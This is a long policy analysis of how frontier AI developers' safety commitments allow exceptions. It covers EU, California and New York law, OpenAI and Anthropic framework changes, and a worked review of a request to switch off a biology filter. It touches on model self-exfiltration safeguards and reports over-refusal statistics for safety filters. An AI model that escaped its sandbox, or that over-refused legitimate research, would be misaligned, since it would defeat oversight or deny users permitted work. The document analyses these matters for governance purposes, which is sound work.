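Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's legal duties apply whether or not a developer signs. According to the law firm Steptoe, the 2026 amendments did not suspend or defer the existing duties for general-purpose models.

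The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on severe risks, contains a principle of proportionality under which scrutiny and documentation should increase with the risk. The glossary defines "appropriate", a word that appears in most of the duties, as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. Signatories agree to interpret every duty in light of the aim of assessing and reducing risk, so "necessary" is better read as requiring safeguards to do enough to meet that aim than as limiting what a developer has to do.

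Under Measure 4.2, signatories proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable. The measure has no exception for what rivals do, but each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and some of the chapter's wording leaves room for a marginal-risk argument. The chapter describes biological and cyber risks partly in terms of "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers. A developer could argue that a rival's model had already lowered those barriers, much as Meta could have argued under its "uniquely enable" threshold.

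The developer would have to make this argument to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. The Office receives a report on each model, with a detailed justification for accepting the risks and the conditions under which that justification would fail. But the developer doesn't need the Office's approval to release the model. If the Office reads a weak argument about rivals and does not act, it has tolerated an exception without having to give reasons.

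The chapter also grants relief openly, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must either have completed the full risk process, with an acceptable result reported to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter's publication. The developer must also know its design and safeguards well, which the chapter assumes for the developer's own models, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must then meet three conditions:

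- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in its capabilities, behaviour or safeguards could be expected to raise the risk materially.

A developer that meets these conditions can skip independent external evaluation for the risk in question. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. The developer still needs appropriate safeguards in both cases. This exception lets a developer do less checking when a model is acceptably safe, whereas OpenAI's section 4.3 lets the company lower its protection when a rival's model is unsafe.

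If the reference model loses its safe status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the checks it skipped. This is a weakness in the relief, since six months is a long time if the reference model lost its status because somebody discovered a dangerous ability that both models share.

### An exemption that depends on other developers

The code contains one exemption that depends on other developers' conduct. Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their models against theft and unauthorised access, but exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download.

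The reasoning is sound for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than the one already available. Published weights also make the trigger permanent and easy to prove.

But the exemption is broader than this reasoning supports. It removes every duty under the commitment, including the duties to use sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out of the company's systems and to check training data for tampering. A stronger model on the internet does not make a weaker one less likely to escape. The developer must still find the risk of losing control acceptable under Measure 4.2, so the public keeps some protection. Even so, a reviewer applying the necessity stage would choose a narrower exemption that lifted only the duties against theft by outsiders.

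"Inferior" is also too vague, because a model could be worse overall than the downloadable one but better at designing pathogens. The AI Office should require the developer to show that its model is inferior in each dangerous capability.

### The derogation for high-risk systems

Article 46 of the AI Act is closer to a well-designed exception. It lets a national regulator authorise a high-risk AI system, such as one that sorts emergency patients, before the developer has finished the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The regulator can do this only for exceptional reasons of public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets. A competitor's release and a developer's revenue are not permitted reasons.

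The authorisation lasts for a limited period while the developer completes the assessment. The regulator may grant it only after concluding that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements for high-risk systems, so the exception postpones the formal proof of safety without changing the safety standard. The regulator must also inform the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. In an emergency, police or civil protection authorities may start using a system first and apply afterwards, but if the regulator refuses, they must stop using it and discard the results.

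These conditions cover much of the four-stage test. The closed list addresses legitimate aim, and the time limit partly addresses necessity. Article 46 does not expressly require the regulator to weigh the gain against the protection lost, perhaps because the system should already be safe enough.

Article 46 applies only to high-risk systems, so a frontier developer could not use it to escape its duties for a general-purpose model. The article will also have little practical use for some time, because the 2026 amendments moved most high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The guide lists no change to Article 46, but its list is incomplete, so a regulator should check the consolidated text before relying on these details.

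The amendments also allow the Commission to limit some of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk products where other EU product law provides equivalent protection. Under the recitals, this must not reduce the level of protection, so a rival's lack of safeguards could not justify such a limit.

### California and New York

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which Senate Bill 53 created, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. The framework must describe how the company approaches thresholds and safeguards, but the law sets no minimum level for either.

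A competitor clause inside such a framework is therefore probably lawful, although the statute does not mention these clauses and a court could disagree. A developer that met every condition of the clause would be complying with its framework. If it skipped one, such as publicly acknowledging the exception, it would break the law. The legislature wrote in its findings that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but this is a statement of purpose and imposes no separate duty.

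In one provision, the legislature rejected the reasoning behind many competitor clauses. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), excludes from "catastrophic risk" the risk from publicly available information, but only if the information is available from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can't use this exclusion for instructions that are available only from a rival's chatbot. The provision makes it harder to argue that the rival's release has left no risk for the framework to address, though it doesn't forbid competitor clauses.

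The federal government can create exceptions by contract without a proportionality review. Senate Bill 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a contract required a model without a safeguard promised in the developer's framework, the developer could argue that it did not have to keep that promise for the contracted work. Neither side would have to show that a narrower exception would have failed, and the public might never see the contract.

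New York has a similar law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The Act requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks but sets no minimum safeguards, so a competitor clause is probably lawful there too. The main difference is that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements. The office could require developers to report and explain every use of an exception.

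| | Must the developer follow its own framework? | Is a competitor clause lawful? | Maximum penalty for breaking the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Probably | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Yes | Probably | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

In both states the amount depends on the severity of the violation. California legislators reduced the state's maximum from $10 million before they passed the bill, according to a State Assembly analysis. A company with $500 million in annual revenue earns $1 million in less than 18 hours, so the fine alone will seldom deter a developer that expects to profit from an unjustified exception. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days of revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher.

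Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties in California, and New York's Act gives private citizens no right to sue. If the Attorney General decides a case isn't worth bringing, the exception stands.

### How OpenAI separates its legal and voluntary duties

OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 to meet "baseline legal requirements" and kept its *Preparedness Framework* for practices that go further. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's official framework under Californian law, so the duty to comply applies most clearly to it. The clause on rivals is in section 4.3 of the *Preparedness Framework*, so it gives OpenAI no clear defence if the company departs from the *Frontier Governance Framework* because of a rival.

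The two documents also set different thresholds for harm. The legal framework covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The voluntary framework defines "severe harm" as at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An exception under section 4.3 could therefore make an attack that kills 200 people more likely without changing the risk of severe harm. A reviewer who checked only the conditions in section 4.3 would miss this added risk, which the law covers.

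Legal duties can also make a company address a risk it has dropped. OpenAI dropped persuasion, but the EU's code requires every signatory to assess harmful manipulation. OpenAI's legal framework includes that risk, although the company describes its approach as exploratory.

The documents are only partly separate. OpenAI writes that they "together describe" its practices, and the legal framework refers readers to the voluntary one for how the company governs deployment. A lawyer for the state could therefore argue that some of the voluntary promises are part of the legal framework, and OpenAI's lawyers could make the same argument about section 4.3.

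California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If OpenAI used section 4.3 secretly while its website still promised a public acknowledgement, the Attorney General could argue that the promise had become misleading, even if it was voluntary. OpenAI could answer that it had made the promise in good faith and that the promise was reasonable at the time. The rule would protect the public better against a concealed exception than against a bad but announced one.

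Outsiders can read only a summary of the framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU's code, so they cannot tell whether the full version contains a clause on rivals. The AI Office can read the full version.

### Whether one review can protect both sides

When a company challenges a requirement, the regulator has to justify limiting the company's freedom. Proportionality review has the same stages when a company wants an exception, but it then protects the public instead of the company, so someone has to justify reducing the public's protection.

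| Stage | Reviewing a requirement | Reviewing an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | May the regulator pursue this aim? | Is the reason for the exception one that may count? |
| Suitability | Would the requirement reduce the risk? | Would lifting it achieve the stated aim? |
| Necessity | Would a lighter duty protect the public as well? | Would a smaller exception serve the aim as well? |
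| Balancing | Does the burden clearly outweigh the protection? | Does the gain outweigh the protection lost? |

German constitutional law prohibits the state from restricting rights too much or protecting them too little. In a 1993 judgment on abortion, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the second limit, known as the *Untermaßverbot*, applies where the state has a duty to protect. The legislature may choose among the options between the two limits. A regulator's exceptions could be held to the same limits.

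The two necessity tests can lead to the same answer. Suppose a regulator requires a biology filter for every user, which stops 95 of every 100 dangerous requests but disrupts 1,000 laboratories. The developer wants to remove the filter for everybody. Exempting only verified laboratories would still stop about 95 requests and would disrupt only 50 laboratories. The universal filter fails the first test because this lighter duty would protect the public about as well. Removing the filter fails the second because the smaller exception would help 950 laboratories and keep nearly all the protection. A reviewer who compares all three options together can reach the limited exemption directly.

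Without such a middle option, the result may depend on who has to prove what. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that the burden of a required safeguard exceeds its benefit. If the regulator must show that the requirement is more likely than not to be worth its burden, the requirement fails. If the developer must show with 75% confidence that an exception is justified, as a reviewer might demand for severe harms, the exception fails too. The developer would then challenge the requirement instead of asking for an exception, and win on the same evidence.

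To prevent this, a combined review needs a single rule for doubtful cases. The EU's standard, as Mougán and colleagues describe it, could serve as that rule, because under it a requirement fails only if its burden *clearly* outweighs its benefit. If "clearly" meant 75% confidence for severe harms, the requirement in this example would stand and the exception would fail. In a legal system where the regulator carries the burden of proof, the legislature would have to choose the rule itself.

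It is harder to ensure that both sides are heard. A developer will pay lawyers to argue that a safeguard is excessive, but in California and New York the people it protects cannot sue to enforce the developer's framework. A regulator could appoint an advocate for the safeguard, with access to the developer's evidence and a right to appeal against an exception. The regulator would also need to publish its reasons when it decides not to act on a known departure from the framework, because otherwise the advocate would have no decision to appeal.

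## Spotting ways around the review: amendments, vague terms and repeated exceptions

Strict review of exceptions gives a developer a reason to work around it. The developer can amend the commitment to remove the duty, interpret a vague term in its own favour, or request a series of exceptions small enough that each one passes. None of these violates the wording of the commitment, and a reviewer who waits for a large, clearly labelled request may never receive one.

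### How Anthropic removed its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, promising to pause training or delay releases whenever its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. The promise had an exception from the start, and GovAI describes how it became broader. Version 1 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2, from October 2024, let it do so if a rival had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

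Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise, so Anthropic no longer needed the exception. For example, protecting model weights from state-backed thieves became one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. Version 3.0 replaced the promise with Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

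GovAI points out that Anthropic has reversed its starting position. The company used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals lacked them. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen only if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also raised the threshold for a written argument explaining how it has reduced risks to acceptable levels. The old policy required this argument for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. The new policy only recommends it, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

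Anthropic's main reason was the collective-action argument. GovAI describes three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, which would leave it behind its rivals. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would give it an incentive to understate its marginal risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which GovAI prefers. But the objection to using the exception assumes that Anthropic would judge its own marginal risk. If an independent reviewer judged it instead, Anthropic would gain much less by understating it.

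### How people judged the change

GovAI's first reaction to the change was "rather negative", but it became more positive after a closer reading, partly because Anthropic had not lowered any protections and partly because Risk Reports also cover some models used only internally. GovAI had also doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause. It still thinks the change makes a dangerous release more likely, because breaking an explicit promise would have attracted far more scrutiny than admitting a high risk in a published report. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding transparency.

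Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it needed to break the promise, but he thinks it did break promises that people had relied on. In his view, the policy now contains "no commitments, only statements of intent". He also says Anthropic is now willing to reach its thresholds before anyone else. That is a little too strong, because the company still promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead.

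Critics on an AI safety forum focused on what Anthropic's staff had told people. According to Zvi, Oliver Habryka recalled more than a dozen times when employees said the policy tied the company to the mast. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted people to hold the company accountable. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh added that the company had used its commitments to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more open to strict rules.

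Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, conceded a good deal of this. He wrote that the first version and many employees' statements had made the commitments look much more ironclad than they were, and that this "merits criticism". He agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment, but said its purpose had been to make regulation more likely. He also said that staff could read early discussions of something like version 3 from January 2025, more than a year before the public heard of it. In the meantime, outsiders were still making decisions based on a promise the company was already reconsidering.

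### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI first warned about Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, on August 18, it told reporters that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributed the rewrite to models approaching or reaching the thresholds envisioned in the framework. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework.

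OpenAI's next steps suggest that it was not trying to escape its rules when it rewrote them, although a company that does so just as a model reaches the highest threshold may be. It tightened its safeguards and classified Astra as Critical while the old text was still in force. In late September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, describes its safeguards during research, internal use and public release.

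Until OpenAI publishes the new framework, outsiders can't tell whether it will keep the clause on rivals or the duty to halt development at the Critical level. Once it is published, a reviewer should check those passages first, because a company can add many safeguards and still remove the one duty that would have required it to stop.

### Whether a weakening amendment should face the test

A reviewer can check whether an amendment weakens a commitment by applying the old and new texts to the same model. If the old text would require a safeguard or delay that the new one wouldn't, the amendment weakens the commitment, whatever the company calls it. The reviewer can also use this comparison to spot a raised threshold or a deleted risk category, such as persuasion, which OpenAI removed in 2025.

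The argument for applying the four stages to such amendments is that otherwise nobody would ask for an exception. A developer that needs ten more weeks to finish its biology safeguard could delete the promise and release the model the next day without having to explain why. The public would lose at least as much protection as under an exception, and probably more, since the deletion would also cover every later model.

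There are good reasons to exempt amendments from proportionality review. Thomas thinks that setting precise thresholds years in advance proved extremely hard, and a company shouldn't have to keep a rule it has learned is useless. If weakening a promise becomes too hard, developers will also promise less to begin with. Constitutional law offers some support too. The German constitution requires two-thirds of both houses to approve an amendment and puts a few principles beyond amendment, but it does not require an amendment to pass a proportionality test. That makes sense because an amendment sets a rule for cases nobody has seen yet, while the four stages of the review work best on one measure and a known set of facts.

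But a two-thirds majority usually needs votes from the opposition, and a company has no opposition. Its executives can propose an amendment to a board that gets most of its information from them. Companies therefore need a different procedure, and the simplest is a notice period. A developer could weaken its commitment freely if it published the change and its reasons six months in advance, and kept the old text in force for any model that had already crossed a threshold or was in training. An amendment that took effect sooner, or that covered such a model, would go through the four stages of review as if it were an exception.

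Anthropic could have met this condition. Its staff were discussing the new approach by January 2025, so the company could have announced the change that August and made it the following February without any review.

Without notice, version 3.0 would have had the most trouble at the necessity stage. Lowering the total risk from all developers is an acceptable aim, and Anthropic could at least plausibly argue that staying at the frontier would serve it. But GovAI names additional promises that Anthropic could have made with relatively little burden, such as minimum spending on its Roadmap goals, or board approval before it deploys any model above a certain capability. The company could also have dropped only the security standards that it thought no single developer could meet, and that narrower amendment would have had a good chance of passing.

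Existing rules put few limits on amendments. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing the framework the law requires, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep their voluntary policies in separate documents. Anthropic says it will try not to make its Roadmap goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". It could apply the same rule to its voluntary policy.

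### Words that decide the outcome

If a commitment is vague enough, a developer can get around the review without amending it. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, measured this vagueness by scoring twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score ran from 0% (the framework does not mention the practice) to 100%, and firm promises earned more than phrases like "we may consider". Two other researchers reviewed all 780 scores, and the team published its reasons for each.

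Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied the best provision from every competitor would have scored 54%, so companies are partly choosing to be vague.

The scores don't measure conduct, since how much a company promises in writing may not reflect how careful it is. The benchmark was deliberately ambitious, and the scoring involved judgement. SaferAI had also helped G42, an Emirati company that came third, to write its framework. The quotations the researchers collected are therefore more useful than the ranking. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as important as pausing development. No company scored 25% or more for defining how much risk it would accept.

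The study also found that two companies had made their language vaguer. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in many places. Its promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some circumstances became a statement that it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind had said it "will" update a model's safety case, but the revised text says the case "may be updated if deemed necessary". It also removed the figure from a threshold that had described AI research doubling in pace, and added a provision that lets it cite rivals' risks when justifying a release. Neither company clearly explained its changes, and a reader who looked only at the headings would have missed most of them.

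What the exception clauses allow depends mostly on a few words. The definitions in the last column are suggestions, and a developer might reasonably choose other figures.

| Words | What they control | A reading that suits the developer | A definition that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "comparable" safeguards (OpenAI) | Whether a rival's conduct triggers the exception | The rival's filter did slightly worse on one test | The rival's filter lets through at least twice as many attacks on the same tests |
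| "meaningfully increase" (OpenAI) | How much risk an exception may add | A rise from 10 to 11 in 1,000 is too small to matter | Any rise above 0.2 in 1,000 |
| "sufficiently minimize" (OpenAI) | What the original promise guarantees | Whatever the company's leaders accept | A stated maximum chance of severe harm |
| "major role" (Anthropic) | Whether the Board and Trust must approve | Marginal risk was one factor among several | The company would have decided differently without the argument |
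| "noteworthy" deviations (Anthropic) | What the company must report | A ten-week gap was only temporary | Any loss of protection that lasts more than a day |

A reviewer can find vague terms by giving two colleagues the same facts and asking them to argue opposite sides. If both can reach their result without stretching the ordinary meaning of the words, the wording is too vague for the case to be decided on the evidence.

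Some terms are vague because developers don't yet know enough to define them. Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, and SaferAI's researchers accept that discretion may be pragmatic when nobody knows which safeguards will work. A developer could therefore leave a term undefined until it first has to apply it, then publish the figure it used, which would bind it in later cases. In the first case, the reviewer should choose the reading that protects the public, much as judges often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it.

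### How followers drift towards the least careful developer

OpenAI's clause requires it to stay "more protective" than the rival whose conduct it cites. Suppose three developers with clauses like this have promised biology filters that stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a fourth company's filter stops only 10%. The three could lower theirs to 30%, 20% and 12% and still comply, because each only has to be more protective than the fourth company, however many careful developers there are.

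If the fourth company then improves its filter to 95%, the original reason for the exceptions is gone, but the exceptions have no end date. The developer at 30% can justify its exception by pointing to the one at 20%, which can point to the one at 12%. The developer at 12% has nobody weaker to cite, but it can change that by moving to 21%. The developer at 20% would then be the weakest and have to move to 22%, and so on. The three might take years to return to the level they promised.

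SaferAI's researchers describe the same dependence in general terms, saying that a company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline against which the others measure themselves. They also report the opposite worry, from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company whose competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan promised that if all competitors were openly "doing the right thing", his company would do as well or better. Zvi replied that being as responsible as the least responsible major rival is not reassuring, though he expects Anthropic to choose to do better.

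Two rules would stop most of the drift. First, a developer shouldn't be able to cite a rival whose safeguards are weak only because that rival is using its own exception. Second, the lower limit should depend partly on the developer's own promise. For example, if the relaxed filter always had to stop at least 80% of dangerous requests, a careless newcomer could not lower that limit to 12%.

### Small exceptions that add up

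The same thing can happen inside one company. In the earlier example, an exception raised the total chance of severe harm over a year from 10 to 11 in 1,000. Suppose a reviewer approves any exception that raises the current total by no more than a tenth, and that rivals' models don't change.

| Exceptions in force | Total risk (in 1,000) | Rise since the last exception | Rise since the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
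| 1 | 11 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 14.6 | 10% | 46% |
| 8 | 21.4 | 10% | 114% |

Every decision follows the reviewer's rule, yet the risk more than doubles. Chris Painter of METR had a similar worry about Anthropic's version 3.0. According to press coverage quoted by Zvi, he was concerned that moving away from clear thresholds could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

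A developer can also split a large exception into pieces. It might loosen its biology filter for textbook topics in March, for approved laboratories in April, for anyone with a university address in May and for large business customers in June. An attacker needs only one of these changes to get past the filter, so if each gives a determined attacker an independent 10% chance, all four together give about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). The benefits may not add up in the same way, because the developer could cite the same biologists as beneficiaries each time. Successive requests involving the same safeguard and beneficiaries are the clearest sign of splitting, and the reviewer should judge them as one.

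### Expiry dates, a register and a running total

Every exception should have an end date. Ninety days is a reasonable maximum, but the exception should end sooner if the rival adds a safeguard or the developer finishes its own. To extend it, the developer would have to make a new request and prove its case again.

Expiry dates may do little to limit exceptions, because renewal can become routine. The detention powers in the Belmarsh case lapsed unless Parliament renewed them each year, and Parliament renewed them twice before the Law Lords ruled against them. A developer that wants to renew an exception for a third time probably no longer intends to keep its commitment. The reviewer should refuse the third renewal and tell the developer to propose an amendment instead, with six months' notice.

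A public register of exceptions would let outsiders see patterns in their use. It should cover all developers, because a reviewer who sees only one company's requests can't tell whether a rival cited in them is also using an exception. Each entry could include the basic facts from the developer's published decision, any renewals, and the estimated added risk, both from that exception alone and combined with the developer's other exceptions.

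The register should also list amendments that weaken commitments and the figures developers have used to define vague terms. A regulator would be the natural body to keep it. Until one does, developers could publish their own entries in a common format.

Finally, the reviewer should compare the risk under each request with the risk when the developer made its promise. The developer could have a fixed allowance, say 2 in 1,000 above that original level. In the example, the two exceptions would add 1 and 1.1 in 1,000, which together exceed the allowance, so the reviewer would refuse the second unless the developer reduced its risk or ended the first. A release of model weights would count against the allowance permanently. Since a developer could understate its risk estimates to stay within the allowance, the reviewer should also limit the number of exceptions in force at once, perhaps to two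 for each safeguard.

An allowance might block a useful exception only because less useful ones came first. The developer can usually avoid this by giving up an older exception. An exception that lowers total risk, as early access for software maintainers might, would not count against the allowance.

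## A complete review of one request

The following case is invented, and so are its figures, except where a sentence names a source.

A developer has promised to keep a biology filter on any model above its biology threshold. The filter is a separate program that blocks dangerous requests and answers. On March 2, a rival releases a model with similar biological ability and weak safeguards. Two weeks later, the developer asks to switch off its filter for all users, under a clause in its commitment that covers such releases. It says that it is losing customers and that the filter keeps interrupting legitimate researchers. An outside panel of three people reviews the request.

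The panel asks which other options the developer's staff discussed. The staff considered a lighter filter for vetted researchers and a retuned filter for everyone.

| Option | Researchers' legitimate requests wrongly refused | Harmful test requests let through |
|---|---|---|
| Current filter | 4% | 2% |
| A: no filter for anyone (the request) | 0.5% | 40% |
| B: lighter filter for vetted researchers only | 0.8% for those researchers | 3% |
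| C: retuned filter for everyone | 2% | 4% |

Option A still stops 60% of harmful requests because the developer also trained the model to refuse them. The 3% for Option B is based on an estimate that one attacker in 20 would pass the vetting. Those attackers would face the lighter filter, which lets 22% of harmful requests through, and the rest would face the current filter, which lets 2% through (0.05 × 22% + 0.95 × 2% = 3%).

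### Whether the figures are realistic

A wrongful refusal rate of 4% is plausible, but only for some ways of counting. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a filter set to wrongly block no more than 5% of single questions in one test set. The filter increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, and Anthropic later reduced the rate on harmless queries to 0.05%. But most of those conversations presumably had nothing to do with biology. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards for all subjects together triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found rates well above that on ordinary medical exam questions.

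The invented 4% is optimistic for professional biology. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it on 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the tasks, and filters, rather than the models themselves, caused most of the refusals. The target of 1% is ambitious but not eccentric. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi put the rate for Fable 5 at about 5% of queries and wanted Anthropic to reach 1% and then 0.1%.

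On harmful requests, Anthropic reported that 86% of attempts to trick an unfiltered model succeeded, compared with 4.4% after it added its first filter. The 2% to 4% in the table is in the right range, but the 40% for Option A may be too low, which would favor the developer. All four figures would be worse on a harder test. Wintermute and colleagues also hid hazards in attached data, such as a file containing a toxin's sequence, and even the strictest combination refused only 62% of those tasks.

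Option C resembles a change Anthropic made in August 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that retuning reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 had started with almost all biology blocked, so a developer with a narrower filter should expect a smaller reduction. Halving the refusals, as Option C does, seems achievable.

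It is less obvious that Option C has to let more harmful requests through. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models tell risky prompts from harmless ones by subtracting the percentage of harmless prompts they refuse from the percentage of risky prompts they refuse. The current filter (98 − 4) and Option C (96 − 2) both score 94 points, so on this measure Option C, the retuned filter, is more permissive but no better at telling the two apart. *BioTIER* (2026), which tested 52 models, found that stronger refusals on the most dangerous subjects need not cause more refusals elsewhere, so the panel should ask whether further training could improve both rates.

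Option B also has real counterparts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model with two sets of safeguards, with the looser set only for vetted users. OpenAI has a similar programme for selected institutions. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that OpenAI's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers.

### Trigger and aim

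The panel first has outside testers send the same 1,000 harmful and 1,000 legitimate requests to the rival's model and the developer's. The two models score within a few points of each other on tests of biological ability. The rival's model lets through 45% of the harmful requests, compared with 2% for the developer's. Anyone with an account can use the rival's model, and people on two public forums are already exchanging advice on getting dangerous answers from it. Based on this evidence, the panel finds that the trigger has been proved.

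The testers need both risky and harmless requests because a low refusal rate alone does not prove that safeguards are weak. In Weidener and colleagues' comparison of 19 models, Grok 4.20 was the best at telling risky prompts from harmless ones but ranked only seventh in how often it refused. They also found that half of the 18 leading models often hedged and then helped anyway, so the testers should read the answers instead of just counting refusals.

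Option A would satisfy a minimum like the one in OpenAI's clause, since 40% is less than 45%, but the panel still has four stages to go through.

At the first stage, the panel rejects "lost customers" as a reason, because revenue alone can't justify weakening a promised safeguard. It accepts researchers' access, and has the developer state this as a precise goal of refusing no more than 1% of researchers' legitimate requests. The developer produces a memo from February 10, three weeks before the rival's release, in which its staff complained that the filter kept stopping vaccine work. This is good evidence that the reason is real. But the request covers every user, and most users aren't researchers, so the panel suspects that the sales department influenced the request's scope.

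The memo also shows that the rival did not cause the researchers' problem, since the filter was already refusing 4% of their requests before March 2. The rival's release matters only because attackers can now use it instead, which may reduce the harm from relaxing the filter.

### Suitability and necessity

Option A is suitable because wrongful refusals fall to 0.5% without the filter. The developer has measured this directly, so the panel doesn't need to rely on a prediction about markets or rivals.

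Option A fails the necessity stage because Option B also meets the aim. Under Option B, vetted researchers would have 0.8% of their requests refused, which is below the developer's 1% target. The share of harmful requests getting through would rise by one percentage point, compared with 38 under Option A. Option A's lower refusal rate of 0.5% does not change this result, because the developer set the target itself and the difference is three requests in a thousand.

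The estimate that one attacker in 20 would pass the vetting could easily be wrong, but an error there would not justify Option A. Even if every attacker passed, Option B would let through only 22% of harmful requests. Option C also lets through far fewer than Option A, but it leaves refusals at 2% and so misses the target.

If vetting is ready now, the review ends here. The panel refuses Option A without weighing anything and invites the developer to ask for Option B.

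### If vetting takes six months

In another version of this case, the only difference is that the developer has no system for vetting researchers and needs six months to build one. It also shows that it can't reliably check even a few laboratories by hand before then.

Six months is a believable time for building the vetting. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with biology largely blocked. By August it had enrolled the first participants in a programme for vetted life scientists. In November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) described the programme as recently expanded. The panel should still ask for the project plan, because a developer that wants Option A has a reason to build the vetting slowly.

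Option B is no longer available, and Option C would leave a third of the desired improvement unachieved. No available alternative clearly defeats Option A, so the panel has to weigh it against keeping the current filter for six months. It rates both sides with the weight formula, treating the abstract weights as equal:

- **Protection lost: serious (4).** The developer's own published examples class unfiltered access for everyone as a serious loss.
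- **Evidence of the loss: plausible (1/2).** The developer ran a long laboratory trial of how much the model helps novices, and the result was inconclusive. It is also unclear how many attackers would have used the rival's model anyway.
- **Gain: moderate (2).** One request in 25 fails, which slows projects down, but researchers can turn to the rival's model or to older tools.
- **Evidence of the gain: reliable (1).** The developer measured the fall in refusals.

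*W* = (4 × 1/2) / (2 × 1) = 2 / 2 = 1

The result is a tie, and assigning different numbers to the grades could break it in either direction, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Here the developer has it, so the filter stays on. If the public had to show that the loss outweighed the gain, the developer could switch the filter off.

An end date would not make Option A acceptable, because somebody who obtains dangerous instructions in May still has them in October. But the panel can also consider a narrower exception, which is to use Option C's retuned filter until the vetting is ready. Suppose researchers make 600,000 legitimate requests over the six months and attackers make 500 harmful ones.

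| Choice for the six months | Legitimate requests wrongly refused | Harmful requests let through |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal: keep the current filter | 24,000 | 10 |
| Narrow exception: Option C | 12,000 | 20 |
| The original request: Option A | 3,000 | 200 |

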